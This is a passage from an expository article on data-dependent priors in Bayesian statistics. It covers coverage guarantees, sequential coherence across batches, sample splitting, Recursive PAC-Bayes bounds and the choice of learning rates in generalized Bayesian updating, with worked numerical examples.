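An analyst who wants a fixed prior could use Jeffreys's prior for μ between −1,000 and 1,000 and set the prior to zero elsewhere. In large samples this would have the right coverage for any μ well inside the range. But she must choose the range, and in small samples a very wide range brings back the problem Stoneking found. Wasserman's result therefore rules out fixed priors only for someone who wants the guarantee at every possible value of μ.

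### Does the pseudolikelihood version agree across batches?

Wasserman points out that his posterior is also the product of a fixed prior and a pseudolikelihood, a function that takes the place of the likelihood. On this reading the prior no longer depends on the data. But batch-wise and joint updating agree only if the pseudolikelihoods of separate batches multiply to give the pseudolikelihood of the combined data, and here they do not. Write c for the lowest value of each batch's likelihood. Then

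all at once: L_A L_B − c_A c_B

in batches: (L_A − c_A)(L_B − c_B).

The first expression requires at least one observation from the second group somewhere in the data, while the second expression requires at least one in each batch.

For example, suppose batch A is a single observation of 0, batch B is a single observation of 4, and the prior on μ is flat.

| Route | Posterior mean of μ |
|---|---|
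| Both at once, using L* | 3.97 |
| In batches, using L* for each | 2.00 |
| A with L*, then B with the ordinary likelihood | 1.95 |
| B with L*, then A with the ordinary likelihood | 3.97 |

In the joint analysis, N(0, 1) easily accounts for the observation at 0, so the second group's mean is probably near 4. If the analyst uses L* for each batch, she has to assign both observations to the second group, so she puts its mean halfway between them. Moving the dependence from the prior to the likelihood therefore doesn't restore sequential coherence.

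One observation per batch is an extreme case. With ten per batch, the chance that none come from the second group is about one in a thousand, so batch-wise and joint updating should usually give similar answers if the groups are far apart. When the groups overlap heavily, it is hard to rule out an empty group from the data, and the disagreement can last longer.

Stoneking builds the minimum number of observations per group into the model, so the prior doesn't depend on the data. An analyst who knows the total sample size can then condition on this model batch by batch and get the same posterior as from joint updating. But requiring each group to supply at least one of ten observations is a different assumption from requiring at least one of twenty, so applying the model separately to each batch would make the batch-wise and joint results disagree again.

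### Priors that match coverage by using the data

A prior whose posterior probabilities equal the coverage of the corresponding intervals, at least approximately, is a probability matching prior. Mukerjee (2008), in *Data-dependent probability matching priors for empirical and related likelihoods*, looks for such priors for a mean when the analyst doesn't want to assume that the data are normal or have any other particular shape. Empirical likelihood is a substitute for the likelihood in this situation. In earlier work with Fang, Mukerjee had found that no fixed prior for the usual empirical likelihood makes the coverage error shrink faster than 1/√n. A data-dependent prior does:

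π(θ) = exp(−gθ/2s),

where s is the standard deviation of the sample and g is its skewness, a measure of how lopsided it is. When the data have a long right tail, this prior tilts the posterior slightly towards lower values.

Mukerjee tested the method on 10,000 simulated samples from each of several distributions. With 20 observations, the upper 95% limit had coverage of 94.9% for uniform data, 93.8% for normal data and 90.6% for exponential data, which are strongly skewed. With eight observations, coverage for exponential data was 85.0%. The order of the error describes how fast it shrinks as the sample grows, so the error can still be large in a small sample.

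Sometimes the data enter the prior only for convenience. Finding a matching prior can mean solving a difficult differential equation. Sweeting (2005), in *On the implementation of local probability matching priors for interest parameters*, replaces the solution with a data-dependent approximation that is much easier to compute and has the same order of accuracy. The approximation is still to a fixed prior, so this is closer to Good's defence of empirical Bayes than to Wasserman's argument.

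Supporters of these priors also have a reply to the charge of incoherence. Mukerjee reports that Clarke, writing in 2007, thought the theorem behind Heath and Sudderth's test had narrower implications than people commonly suppose. Clarke proposed a different test, which limits the information in the prior. Wasserman's prior passes it, but this answers the charge only for someone willing to accept Clarke's test in place of Heath and Sudderth's.

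### Strong matching

Reid (2021), in *Data-dependent priors*, claims more broadly that data-dependent priors are necessary for strong matching in parametric problems. Fraser and Reid (1999), in *Strong matching of frequentist and Bayesian inference*, define strong matching as equality between the p-value for a hypothesised value of some quantity and the posterior probability that the quantity exceeds that value. For a normal mean with a flat prior, the two are always equal.

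They stop being equal when the quantity of interest is a curved function of the parameters. Fraser and Reid's example has two observations, each from a normal distribution with variance 1 and its own unknown mean. The quantity of interest is the distance from the pair of means to a fixed point. Suppose the observed pair lies one unit from that point. If the true distance were 1, the data would land this close or closer 27% of the time. With flat priors on the two means, the posterior probability that the distance exceeds 1 is 73%. Noise tends to push the data outward, and the flat prior then puts the means even farther out. This is a small version of Stein's problem with the sum of 100 squared means.

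The flat prior works well for each mean separately, but the analyst needs a different prior for the distance. Fraser, Bédard and colleagues find in *Bayes, Reproducibility, and the Quest for Truth* that the required prior usually depends on the data as well as on the quantity of interest.

They see this as an argument against the Bayesian approach because, they say, a prior of this kind takes more work than a direct frequentist calculation and gives less accurate results. This is a strong objection if coverage is the only goal, since the analyst could report a confidence interval without mentioning a prior. An analyst who wants a full posterior, perhaps for a later analysis, still has a reason to use such a prior. But she would have one posterior for each mean and another for the distance, these would be inconsistent with each other, and it is unclear which she should use later.

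### Priors centred on a good estimate

Long-run performance can also mean how quickly the posterior concentrates around the true value. A posterior has concentration rate ε if, as the sample grows, the average posterior probability of values farther than Mε from the truth goes to zero. Here ε also shrinks as the sample grows, and M is a large enough constant.

To prove a good rate, statisticians normally have to show that the prior puts enough weight near the true value, whatever it is. This is hard in problems with very many unknowns, where simple choices such as normal priors can give rates that are too slow. In *Optimal Bayesian posterior concentration rates with empirical priors*, Martin and Walker (2016) avoid this difficulty by centring the prior on a good estimate, such as the maximum likelihood estimate. The analyst knows the estimate, so she can easily put enough weight near it.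 Convenient normal priors then reach the best possible rate in several such problems.

They ask why anyone should multiply such a prior by the likelihood when the prior already uses the data. They answer that the estimate supplies a centre and a scale but not the dependence between the unknowns, which the likelihood adds.

A good rate does not guarantee good coverage, because the rate holds only up to the constant M, and a posterior can meet it while being too narrow. Martin and Walker's simplest example is the normal mean with variance 1. The prior N(sample mean, s²) meets their conditions if s is proportional to 1/√n, whatever the constant of proportionality. If s² = 1/n, the prior contains as much information as the whole sample, so the posterior variance is half what it should be. The 95% interval then contains θ only 83.4% of the time for every n. If s² = 1/(9n), coverage is 46.5%. The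 earlier prior, N(sample mean, 1), contains only as much information as one observation, so its coverage error shrinks as n grows.

### When estimated hyperparameters count as known

A related problem is that empirical Bayes intervals contain the true value too rarely when the analyst treats estimated hyperparameters as known. Polson and colleagues cite calculations by Morris (1983), Laird and Louis (1987), and Carlin and Gelfand (1990) that show this. The shortfall depends on how precisely the analyst estimated the hyperparameters.

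In the earlier model with eight groups, if the analyst estimates only μ, the centre of the true means, her 95% interval for a group's mean covers the true mean 93.5% of the time, averaged over groups and samples. With four groups, the coverage is 92.0%. With hundreds of groups, the shortfall from 95% would be negligible.

Estimating the variance of the true means as well makes coverage much worse. With eight groups, the maximum likelihood estimate of this variance is zero in 22% of samples, even though the true variance is 1. In those samples the interval has no width and misses the true value, so coverage can't exceed 78%. With 20 groups, the estimate is zero in about 5% of samples.

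Laird and Louis proposed bootstrap and asymptotic corrections. In a bootstrap correction, the analyst simulates new datasets from the fitted model, re-estimates the hyperparameters from each one, and averages the resulting posteriors. In the eight-group model with only μ unknown, this gives the same posterior variance as the hierarchical analysis with a flat prior on μ. The correction works less well when the estimated variance of the true means is zero, because the analyst then simulates groups with identical means, and about two thirds of the simulated datasets give an estimate of zero again.

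Polson and colleagues see these corrections as an implicit admission that hierarchical Bayes was the right method. A defender of empirical Bayes could reply that the bootstrap restores coverage without requiring a choice of hyperprior. But data from new groups can't change a corrected posterior for one group's mean unless the analyst also carries μ forward, as in the hierarchical model.

### From one analysis to many

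These guarantees all concern a single analysis of n observations and can fail when someone combines several analyses. Suppose 25 analysts each have four observations from N(θ, 1) and each use a prior centred on their own sample mean, with variance 1. Each posterior then has the precision of five observations instead of four. Multiplying the posteriors gives an interval with 92.0% coverage, compared with 94.9% if one analyst had used the same rule on all 100 observations. Adding more batches of four leaves the coverage at 92.0%, because the error depends on the batch size and not on the total number of observations.

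Errors in the centre of the posterior do more damage, because they don't average out across batches as random errors do. Mukerjee's prior shifts the centre by about gs/2n. For exponential data with a mean of 1, the standard deviation is 1 and the skewness is 2, so the shift is about 1/n. With 100 observations this is 0.01, a tenth of a posterior standard deviation, and it helps give the upper limit the right coverage. Suppose 100 analysts each apply the method to 100 observations and multiply their posteriors. The combined posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01, but its centre is still about 0.01 too low, so the upper 95% limit exceeds the true mean only about 74% of the time. If one analyst had applied the prior once to all 10,000 observations, the shift would have been about 0.0001.

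Carrying a posterior forward is safer than multiplying posteriors, since the data-dependent prior enters only once. It can even give better coverage than a joint analysis. With Martin and Walker's prior and s² = 1/n, an analyst who sets the prior from 100 observations and then updates on 900 more has coverage of 92.9%, compared with 83.4% if she sets it from all 1,000 at once.

Correct coverage at each sample size also doesn't guarantee the same coverage across a sequence of reports. The flat prior for a normal mean gives intervals with exactly 95% coverage after 100 observations and after 200, but the chance that both intervals contain θ is about 92%. If the analyst decides when to stop by looking at the results, the coverage of her final interval depends on the stopping rule. According to Mukerjee, Sweeting's *Coverage probability bias, objective Bayes and the likelihood principle* shows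 the importance of data-dependent matching priors when the sample size is random, as it is under a stopping rule.

An analyst who specifies a sequence of updates in advance can calculate the coverage of the whole sequence and choose a prior to suit it. Someone who inherits a posterior from a published study usually can't, because the original analyst chose the prior without knowing what data would come next.

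## Can the data be divided or down-weighted so that nothing is counted twice?

The usual complaint about data-dependent priors is that they use the data twice. An obvious remedy is to identify the part of the data the prior used and update only on the rest.

### Updating on what is left

Suppose the analyst computed her prior from a statistic T, which is some summary of the data x. The likelihood splits into two factors:

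p(x | θ) = p(T | θ) p(x | T, θ).

The first factor holds the information in T, and the second holds whatever the full data add for someone who already knows T. Her prior π_T has used T, so she updates with the second factor alone:

posterior ∝ π_T(θ) p(x | T, θ).

Updating π_T on the remaining data is ordinary Bayesian updating if π_T is the posterior that some fixed prior p(θ) gives after observing T. Then π_T(θ) ∝ p(θ) p(T | θ), and multiplying by the likelihood of the remaining data given T and θ gives the fixed prior's posterior on all the data, so batch-wise and joint updating agree. If π_T came from some other rule, the data still count only once, but there may be no fixed prior that gives the same answers.

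For the analyst who uses N(sample mean, 1) as her prior, this repair leaves nothing to update on. When normal data have known variance, the scatter of the observations around their mean T has the same distribution whatever θ is, so p(x | T, θ) does not depend on θ. With eight observations averaging 2, her posterior is the same as her prior, N(2, 1), which is only as precise as a single observation would make it under a flat prior. A flat prior updated on all eight would have given N(2, 1/8).

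Other statistics leave more information about θ for the likelihood to add. In large samples, the median of normal data carries 2/π of the information, or about 64%, so a prior built from the median of 100 observations leaves roughly 36 observations' worth. The sample variance leaves all of it, because its distribution does not depend on θ when the noise variance is known. An analyst who uses the prior N(0, sample variance) and then the full likelihood has therefore counted nothing twice. But a second batch would change her prior, so her batch-wise and joint answers still disagree. Fixing either double counting or the loss of sequential coherence does not always fix the other.

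### Splitting the sample

Working out p(x | T, θ) can be hard, but it is easy when T is one batch of observations, because p(x | T, θ) is then the likelihood of the other batches. Sample splitting uses one batch to set the prior and the rest to update it. Intrinsic Bayes factors apply the same idea to very small training samples.

If the data are split and the prior is a poor summary of the batch used to set it, the posterior depends on which batch that was. In the earlier example, batch A has four observations averaging 1 and batch B has four averaging 3. An analyst who sets the prior N(1, 1) from A and updates only on B gets a posterior mean of 2.6. If she swaps the batches, she gets 1.4.

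| Prior for θ | Data used to update | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(2, 1), from the mean of all eight | All eight | 2.0 | 1/9 |
| N(2, 1), from the mean of all eight | All eight, given their mean | 2.0 | 1 |
| N(1, 1), from the mean of A | B only | 2.6 | 1/5 |
| N(3, 1), from the mean of B | A only | 1.4 | 1/5 |
| N(1, 1/4), the posterior from A with a flat prior | B only | 2.0 | 1/8 |

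Splitting the data has removed the double counting but made the order matter over five times as much. The gap between the two orders is now 1.2, compared with 0.22 when she used the first batch both to set the prior and to update it. The gap grew because whichever batch sets the prior counts as one observation, while the other counts as four. Her intervals are at least cautious, since a 95% interval contains θ 96.6% of the time. The last row shows that the prior is at fault, not the split, because a prior with variance 1/4 keeps all of batch A's information about θ.

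### Why PAC-Bayes priors lost their confidence

Researchers in machine learning have studied the cost of splitting in work on PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Such a bound is a guarantee about how often a classifier will make mistakes on new data. The classifier is randomised, which means that it draws a prediction rule from a distribution ρ each time it has to predict. The analyst chooses a prior distribution π over the rules, looks at n examples, and then chooses ρ however she likes. Write L̂ for the error rate of ρ on those examples and L for its error rate on new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

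kl(L̂ ‖ L) ≤ [KL(ρ ‖ π) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

The left side measures how far apart the two error rates are, and KL(ρ ‖ π) measures how far ρ is from the prior π. The guarantee is therefore tight if n is large and the prior already favoured good rules. But it holds only if π does not depend on the n examples.

The standard response in PAC-Bayes, which *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces to Ambroladze and colleagues (2007), is to build the prior π from part of the data and compute the bound on the rest. This improves the prior but leaves a smaller n for the bound. It also discards the information about how much data went into the prior. A Bayesian who inherits N(1, 1/4) can see from the variance that it is worth four unit-variance observations. The spread of a PAC-Bayes prior describes how the classifier randomises, not how certain its error rate is, so the bound treats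 a prior trained on 30 examples like one trained on 30,000. If an analyst updates through a series of batches, the only sample size that enters the final guarantee is that of the last batch.

### How Recursive PAC-Bayes recovers it

The solution in Wu and colleagues starts by rewriting the error rate of ρ, with S₁ for the data that built the prior and S₂ for the rest:

L(ρ) = [L(ρ) − γL(π)] + γL(π).

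Here γ is a number such as 1/2, which the analyst must choose without looking at S₂. The last term is a fraction of the prior's own error rate. Although π depends on S₁, it is also a posterior relative to an earlier prior π₀ that used no data, so the standard bound applies to π using all the examples, including S₁, with a term KL(π ‖ π₀) that loosens it. The analyst uses S₂ to bound the bracketed term, called the excess loss. The excess loss is often easier to estimate than the error rate itself, because ρ and π tend to make mistakes on the same examples and those mistakes partly cancel.

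She can then split S₁ again and treat π in the same way, for as many steps as she likes. At each step, the new bound is the bound on the excess loss plus γ times the previous bound. In the last step of one eight-step run with γ = 1/2, the bound on the excess loss was 0.074 and the previous bound was 0.166, so the final bound was about 0.158.

This procedure uses S₁ both to build π and to test it, but its bound includes a penalty for the reuse. The KL term grows as π fits S₁ more closely, and the steps have to share the permitted failure probability δ. The analyst with the prior N(sample mean, 1) applies no penalty for having chosen the prior's centre from the data.

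Wu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of 60,000 training images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (clothing). The table shows error rates on separate test images and the guaranteed upper bounds on those rates.

| Method | MNIST error | MNIST bound | Fashion error | Fashion bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior uses no data | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Half the data build the prior | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
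| Same split, with excess loss relative to one trained rule | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 steps | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 steps | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
| Recursive, 8 steps | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

Simple splitting tightened the bound but made the classifier worse. Two recursive steps gave a better classifier than any older method, but the bound was looser than the tightest older one. The clear gains came from using more steps, with small early batches (469 images in the first of eight) and half the data kept for the last. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026), a textbook by one of the recursive method's inventors, has a section on the method.

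The method's sequential updates are not coherent, although the paper's subtitle describes them as "with no information loss". The same 60,000 digits gave a bound of 32% or 16% depending on how many batches they were cut into. The latest posterior is also not enough to continue from, because computing the bound requires every earlier prior and that prior's error rate on the later batches. Wu and colleagues leave open how well the method works when data arrive over time and the analyst can't choose the batches.

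### Giving the data a smaller weight

The analyst can also keep all the observations, rather than setting some aside, and raise the likelihood to a power below 1. The prior N(sample mean, 1) carries as much information as one observation, so with n observations she could use the power (n − 1)/n. For the eight observations this is 7/8, and the posterior is N(2, 1/8), the same as with a flat prior. Fractional Bayes factors split the likelihood in a similar way.

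In this example, down-weighting also restores sequential coherence, provided she applies it only to the batch that sets the prior. Raising batch A's likelihood to the power 3/4 gives N(1, 1/4), and updating on batch B with full weight then gives N(2, 1/8). The correction is exact because the density of N(sample mean, 1) is proportional to the likelihood raised to the power 1/n. Few data-dependent priors have this form.

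Martin, Mess and Walker (2018), in *Empirical Bayes posterior concentration in sparse high-dimensional linear models*, use a fractional power for regressions with far more variables than observations, such as genetic studies with 100,000 features and 1,000 subjects. They centre the prior for each set of variables on its least-squares estimate, then raise the likelihood to a power α below 1 so that the posterior doesn't follow the data too closely. Their theorems hold for any α below 1, however close, and for any prior width, so the power need not offset the prior's use of the data. With noise variance 1 and α = 0.99, a prior containing a tenth as much information as the data would give a posterior containing 1.09 times as much. They keep the prior wide, which makes any excess small.

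They also point out that, for a likelihood L and prior π,

L^α × π = L × (π / L^(1−α)).

Down-weighting the likelihood is equivalent to using the full likelihood with a second data-dependent prior, which counteracts the first by penalising the values of θ that fit the data best.

### Which updates pass the batch test?

Bissiri and colleagues, whose framework appeared in its final form in 2016, asked which ways of updating on a loss l(θ, x) give the same answer in batches as all at once. Besides this requirement, they assume:

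- Restricting attention to some values of θ and then updating gives the same result as updating and then restricting.
- A larger loss for some values, with the rest unchanged, lowers their probability.
- A loss that is the same for every θ leaves the prior unchanged.
- Adding a constant to the loss makes no difference.

The update must then have the form

posterior ∝ exp(−w l(θ, x)) × prior,

for some positive number w, the learning rate.

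The exponential form follows from how updating changes odds. Because of the restriction assumption, the new odds between two values of θ can depend only on their old odds and the difference d between their losses. For any three values, the odds of the first against the third must equal the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third, both before and after updating. This is possible only if the update multiplies the old odds by some factor g(d). For updating on two batches in turn to give the same result as updating once on their combined loss, g(d₁ + d₂) must equal g(d₁) g(d₂), and the only decreasing functions with this property are exponentials, e^(−wd). Bissiri and colleagues prove the result for three values and say that it extends easily to any countable set.

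The analyst can use the loss |θ − x| to learn about a median, for example, without modelling the whole distribution of the data. However, she has to choose w. When the loss is the negative log-likelihood, w = 1 gives Bayes' rule, but other losses have no natural scale.

### Overcounting that passes

No assumption on the list limits the size of w. Suppose the analyst uses the fixed prior N(0, 1) and squares every likelihood, as one learner did with the coin, so that w = 2. Regardless of how she orders or divides the data, her posterior after batches A and B is N(32/17, 1/17). But a variance of 1/17 corresponds to sixteen observations plus a prior worth one observation, and she has only eight observations.

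The analyst with the data-centred prior overcounts by one observation and fails the batch test, while the analyst who squares the likelihood overcounts by eight and passes. Sequential coherence therefore does not detect double counting as such, since it only requires the analyst to count in the same way however the data are split into batches.

A result in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* helps explain why. If the total of exp(−w l(θ, x)) over all possible data x is the same for every θ, the update is ordinary Bayesian updating with some likelihood, though perhaps not the one the analyst had in mind. Squaring the density of N(θ, 1) and rescaling gives N(θ, 1/2), so an analyst who does this updates as if her instrument were more precise. For the coins from the bag, squaring 3/4 and 1/4 and rescaling gives 9/10 and 1/10. The learner who squared likelihoods lost money to a bookmaker only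 because she updated with 9/10 and 1/10 but forecast tosses with 3/4 and 1/4. If she had used 9/10 and 1/10 for both, her beliefs would have been coherent but still wrong about the coins in the bag.

This reinterpretation doesn't always work. Suppose the bag also held some fair coins. To reproduce the squared likelihoods, the first two kinds would still need to land heads with probabilities 9/10 and 1/10, but the fair coins would need a probability of 2/5 for heads and 2/5 for tails, which do not add up to one.

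### Estimating the learning rate from the data

A learning rate w below 1 can correct a model that understates the noise in the data. If the analyst assumes that observations have variance 1 and they really have variance 4, each observation carries a quarter of the information she thinks it does, and w = 1/4 gives the posterior the right spread. But she doesn't know the true variance, so she is tempted to estimate w.

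An estimated rate generally fails the batch test even with a fixed prior. Write l_A and l_B for the total losses on the two batches. The exponents, apart from the minus sign, are

all at once: w(A, B) × (l_A + l_B)

in batches: w(A) × l_A + w(B) × l_B.

Unless the two losses have a special relationship, these lead to the same posterior only if all three rates are equal.

For the squared loss (θ − x)² and a normal prior centred on zero, Bissiri and colleagues suggest, among other options, setting the learning rate w to half the inverse of the average squared error from predicting each observation with the mean of the others. Suppose batch A is 0, 0, 2, 2 and batch B is 2, 2, 4, 4, with the prior N(0, 1). Each batch gives w = 0.28, but together they give 0.19, because the combined scatter includes the gap between the batches. Updating in batches gives a mean of 1.64 and a variance of 0.18,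 while updating once gives 1.51 and 0.25. The procedure is order-invariant, because each batch keeps its own rate whichever comes first, but it is not sequentially coherent, because batch-wise and joint updating give different results.

*A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) compares four more elaborate rules. SafeBayes chooses the rate at which the posterior from earlier observations best predicts each new one, so the chosen rate can depend on the order of observations even within a batch. Holmes and Walker set the rate so that the analyst's expected information gain equals what it would be if her model were right. Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior's spread to that of a bootstrap. Syring and Martin adjust the rate until the posterior intervals have the right coverage in bootstrap samples. This last method was the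 most reliable for coverage, though in some examples the model was too wrong for any of the four to correct for it.

How these rates behave as data accumulate affects how badly the batches disagree. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a regression 1,000 times at most sample sizes, up to 5,000 observations, sometimes leaving out a variable that mattered. They found three patterns:

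- With SafeBayes, and with ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation, the rate seemed to settle at a constant.
- With a Bayesian form of cross-validation and a wrong model, it fell towards zero roughly like 1/n.
- With the same method and a correct model, or with a single split into training and test data, about half the estimates were effectively infinite and the rest drifted towards zero, roughly like n^(−0.6).

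In the first case, the disagreement between batches should fade in large samples. In the second it does not, because the rate is c/n, so the total weight on the data (n times the rate) is c at any sample size. An analyst who splits 1,000 observations into ten batches and estimates a rate for each therefore gives the data ten times the weight they would get in a single analysis. The third case is worse because an infinite rate puts the whole posterior on the best-fitting value, and no later batch can move it. If each of ten batches independently has a 50% chance of producing an infinite rate, the chance that at least one does is 99.9%.

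Ray and colleagues also work out how fast a rate can fall before the usual large-sample results fail. If it shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, but at 1/n the data never outweigh the prior. For the posterior mean to be as good as the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate must shrink more slowly than 1/√n. The prior shifts the mean by an amount of order 1/(n × rate), which is as large as the sampling error when the rate is of order 1/√n.

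Empirical Bayes chooses hyperparameters by maximising the marginal likelihood. *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) shows that this method fails for w in possibility theory, which rates each value of θ by how compatible it is with the evidence, on a scale whose maximum is 1. Raising w can only lower the possibilistic marginal likelihood, so maximising it always selects the smallest value allowed, and the paper therefore says that "one cannot learn how well one knows something". Maximisation also selects the smallest w when using probabilities if the loss is never negative, because exp(−w l) then falls as w rises.

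Bissiri and colleagues suggest treating w as another unknown and multiplying the update by w^ξ, which favours larger values of w and stops it from collapsing to zero. The analyst then has to choose ξ. For squared loss, including a factor of w^(1/2) for each observation gives the ordinary normal likelihood with unknown variance. Batch-wise and joint updating then agree, provided she fixes the prior on θ and w in advance and carries both forward. This is again the hierarchical solution, and it works because she has specified a sampling model, which she was using a loss to avoid.

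### Giving up the requirement

Some statisticians would rather drop the batch requirement. Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, start from the fact that the Bayesian posterior is the distribution q that minimises

(expected loss under q) + KL(q ‖ prior).

They let the analyst change the loss, replace KL with another measure of distance from the prior, and restrict q to distributions that she can feasibly compute. Changing the distance usually destroys the agreement between batch-wise and joint updating. For example, suppose we replace KL with half the chi-squared divergence for the coins from the bag. This divergence is the sum of (q − prior)²/(2 × prior) over the two coins. Updating on a head and then a tail gives the heads-prone coin a probability of 0.58, updating on a tail and then a head gives 0.42, and updating on both together gives 0.5.

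Knoblauch and colleagues consider the freedom to violate the requirement desirable. They argue, and repeat in the later version (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2022, *An Optimization-centric View on Bayes' Rule*), that the requirement makes sense only if the prior expresses the analyst's best judgement and she has unlimited computing power. Neither condition holds for a large neural network. The usual prior treats the network's weights as independent and favours one best setting, although weights in successive layers depend on one another and many settings work equally well.

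This is a good reason to limit such a prior's effect, but a weaker reason to accept an answer that depends on how the data were divided, because a bad prior doesn't make one division better than another. The argument about computing power is more persuasive. If the analyst can store only a simple approximation after each batch, some disagreement may be unavoidable, but she can choose the approximation with that in mind.

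### Beliefs and decisions

In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, Kenichiro McAlinn and Kōsaku Takanashi keep the batch requirement but deny that meeting it makes a posterior a belief. They distinguish belief posteriors, which are conditional probabilities under a joint model of θ and the data, from decision posteriors, which are rules for choosing an action at random after seeing the data. The "prior" of a decision posterior is a baseline the analyst is reluctant to depart from, whether or not she believes it. They prove that a loss-based posterior is a belief posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that does not involve θ.

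Someone who ranks random choices by expected utility alone can always do at least as well by picking the single best action, so the posterior would collapse to a point. A decision posterior stays spread out because the analyst also applies a penalty for moving away from the baseline. McAlinn and Takanashi show that the batch requirement, together with the condition that unrelated problems should not affect each other's answers, leads to KL as the penalty and hence to the exponential update. They add that the second condition is unreasonable for some problems, such as those with network effects or a constraint that links all the parts. The argument no longer singles out KL for these problems, and another penalty may be better.

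The spread of a decision posterior therefore reflects the learning rate and the penalty for moving away from the prior, and need not match anyone's uncertainty about θ. Bayes factors also lose their meaning. Adding 0.5 to one model's loss for each of 100 observations leaves its posterior unchanged but, with a learning rate of 1, divides its marginal likelihood by e⁵⁰. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by how well they predict and reporting the learning rate and how the analyst chose it.

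An analyst with a data-centred prior could use this defence and call the prior a baseline, so that she would no longer have to explain how she could have believed it before seeing the data. But she could not then tell a colleague that her posterior shows what the evidence supports. If she recomputed the baseline with every batch, she would also violate the batch requirement for decision posteriors.

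## How much does the disagreement matter in practice?

An analyst using a data-dependent prior can often calculate in advance how much her answer could depend on the order of the data. For a normal mean, a short formula gives the disagreement between batch-wise and joint updating, which is tiny in most large datasets. The disagreement can stay large when the prior collapses, or when each unknown has only a few observations of its own.

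### A formula for the gap

Suppose each observation has variance 1, and the analyst centres her prior on the mean of whichever batch she takes first. The prior is worth k observations, so its variance is 1/k. Batch A has n_A observations with mean a, batch B has n_B observations with mean b, and N is the total. The posterior means are

A, then B: [(n_A + k)a + n_B b] / (N + k)

B, then A: [n_A a + (n_B + k)b] / (N + k).

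Subtracting the first from the second leaves

(b − a) × k/(N + k).

In the worked example, the batch means differ by 2, k is 1 and N is 8, so the gap is 0.22. With 800 observations and the same difference in means, the gap is 0.0025.

If two batches of 400 shared the same θ, their means would almost never differ by as much as 2, which is 28 standard errors. Even with four observations in each batch, a difference of 2 is 2.8 standard errors, so the worked example exaggerates the usual gap. The table shows what happens when the batches are the same size and their means differ by one standard error.

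| Observations in total | Difference between batch means | Gap between the two orders | Gap as a share of the posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.079 | 24% |
| 80 | 0.22 | 0.0028 | 2.5% |
| 800 | 0.07 | 0.0001 | 0.25% |

The last column is roughly 2k/N, so the analyst needs about 20 times as many observations as her prior is worth to keep the typical gap below a tenth of a posterior standard deviation.

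This assumes that k stays fixed as the data grow. Some methods give the prior as much weight as the whole batch used to set it. With two equal batches, k is then N/2 and k/(N + k) is 1/3, so the typical gap is about 0.8 posterior standard deviations at every sample size.

### Where more data do not help

A prior that has collapsed to a point has the same weight as infinitely many observations. The factor multiplying the difference between the batch means is then 1, so the results from the two orders differ by that full difference.

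This can easily happen when the analyst estimates how much groups vary. *Estimating Random Effects via Adjustment for Density Maximization* (2011) explains that if the true variance between groups is close to zero, the maximum likelihood estimate is exactly zero more than half the time. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the true variance between groups is 0.25 and the analyst knows the overall mean. The estimate is then zero in 40% of samples with eight groups and in 7% with 100. When it is zero, she can't compute the usual standard error from the curvature of the likelihood, because the likelihood has no peak there and falls as the variance increases from zero.

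*A Hierarchical Model for the Ages of Galactic Halo White Dwarfs* (2017) deals with this problem in astronomy, where an estimated spread of zero would make all the stars the same age. It avoids zero by maximising over the logarithm of the spread τ, or over 1/τ. This multiplies the function being maximised by τ or τ² respectively, so the function is zero when τ is zero. With few groups, the estimate depends heavily on which version the analyst picks. For eight groups with noise variance 1 and an average squared deviation of 1 from their mean, the ordinary estimate of τ² is 0, the logarithm gives 0.55 and the reciprocal gives 1. With 800 such groups, the three estimates are 0, 0.04 and 0.05.

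Rognon-Vael and Rossell recommend a similar fix for variable selection, where estimated inclusion probabilities can reach 0 or 1. They put a weak prior on the hyperparameters so that each inclusion probability has at least a 95% chance of being between 0.001 and 0.999. Petrone and colleagues advise against maximising over the spread of a prior unless the analyst wants strong shrinkage.

Having few groups causes problems even without a collapse. Polson and colleagues warn that the approximate corrections may work worst where they are most needed. Suppose the analyst in the earlier eight-group model estimates the overall mean μ from the first four groups and carries her posterior for θ₁ forward. Her estimate of θ₁ will typically differ by 0.35 posterior standard deviations from what she would get by refitting to all eight. The typical gap grows to 0.5 as more groups arrive.

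Problems with as many unknowns as observations are difficult for a related reason. The N that matters is the number of observations that bear directly on each unknown, which may stay at one however large the dataset becomes. In Rognon-Vael and Rossell's regression model, the penalty for adding a variable is, on the log scale,

½ log(1 + gn) + log(1/ω − 1),

where n is the number of observations, g sets the width of the prior on the coefficients and ω is the prior inclusion probability. With 1,000 observations and g = 1, the first term is 3.5. The second is 3.9 if the analyst estimates ω at 2%, and 4.6 if she estimates it at 1%. So if one batch suggests 2% and another suggests 1%, the odds against every variable double. A variable with a posterior probability of one half drops to about one third.

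More data would resolve the disagreement over any variable with a clear effect, but in these problems the number of candidate variables often grows with the data. Rognon-Vael and Rossell show that empirical and fully Bayesian answers may then disagree even in the limit. In their examples the two mostly agreed, with moderate differences in the colon cancer study.

Comparisons between hypotheses also need more care than estimates, since at modest sample sizes the disagreement can reverse which hypothesis a Bayes factor favours.

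### Data split across machines

When a dataset is too large for one computer, analysts often split it across many, compute a posterior on each and multiply the results. Each batch's posterior includes its own prior, so adding batches doesn't reduce the error, as in the earlier case of 25 analysts.

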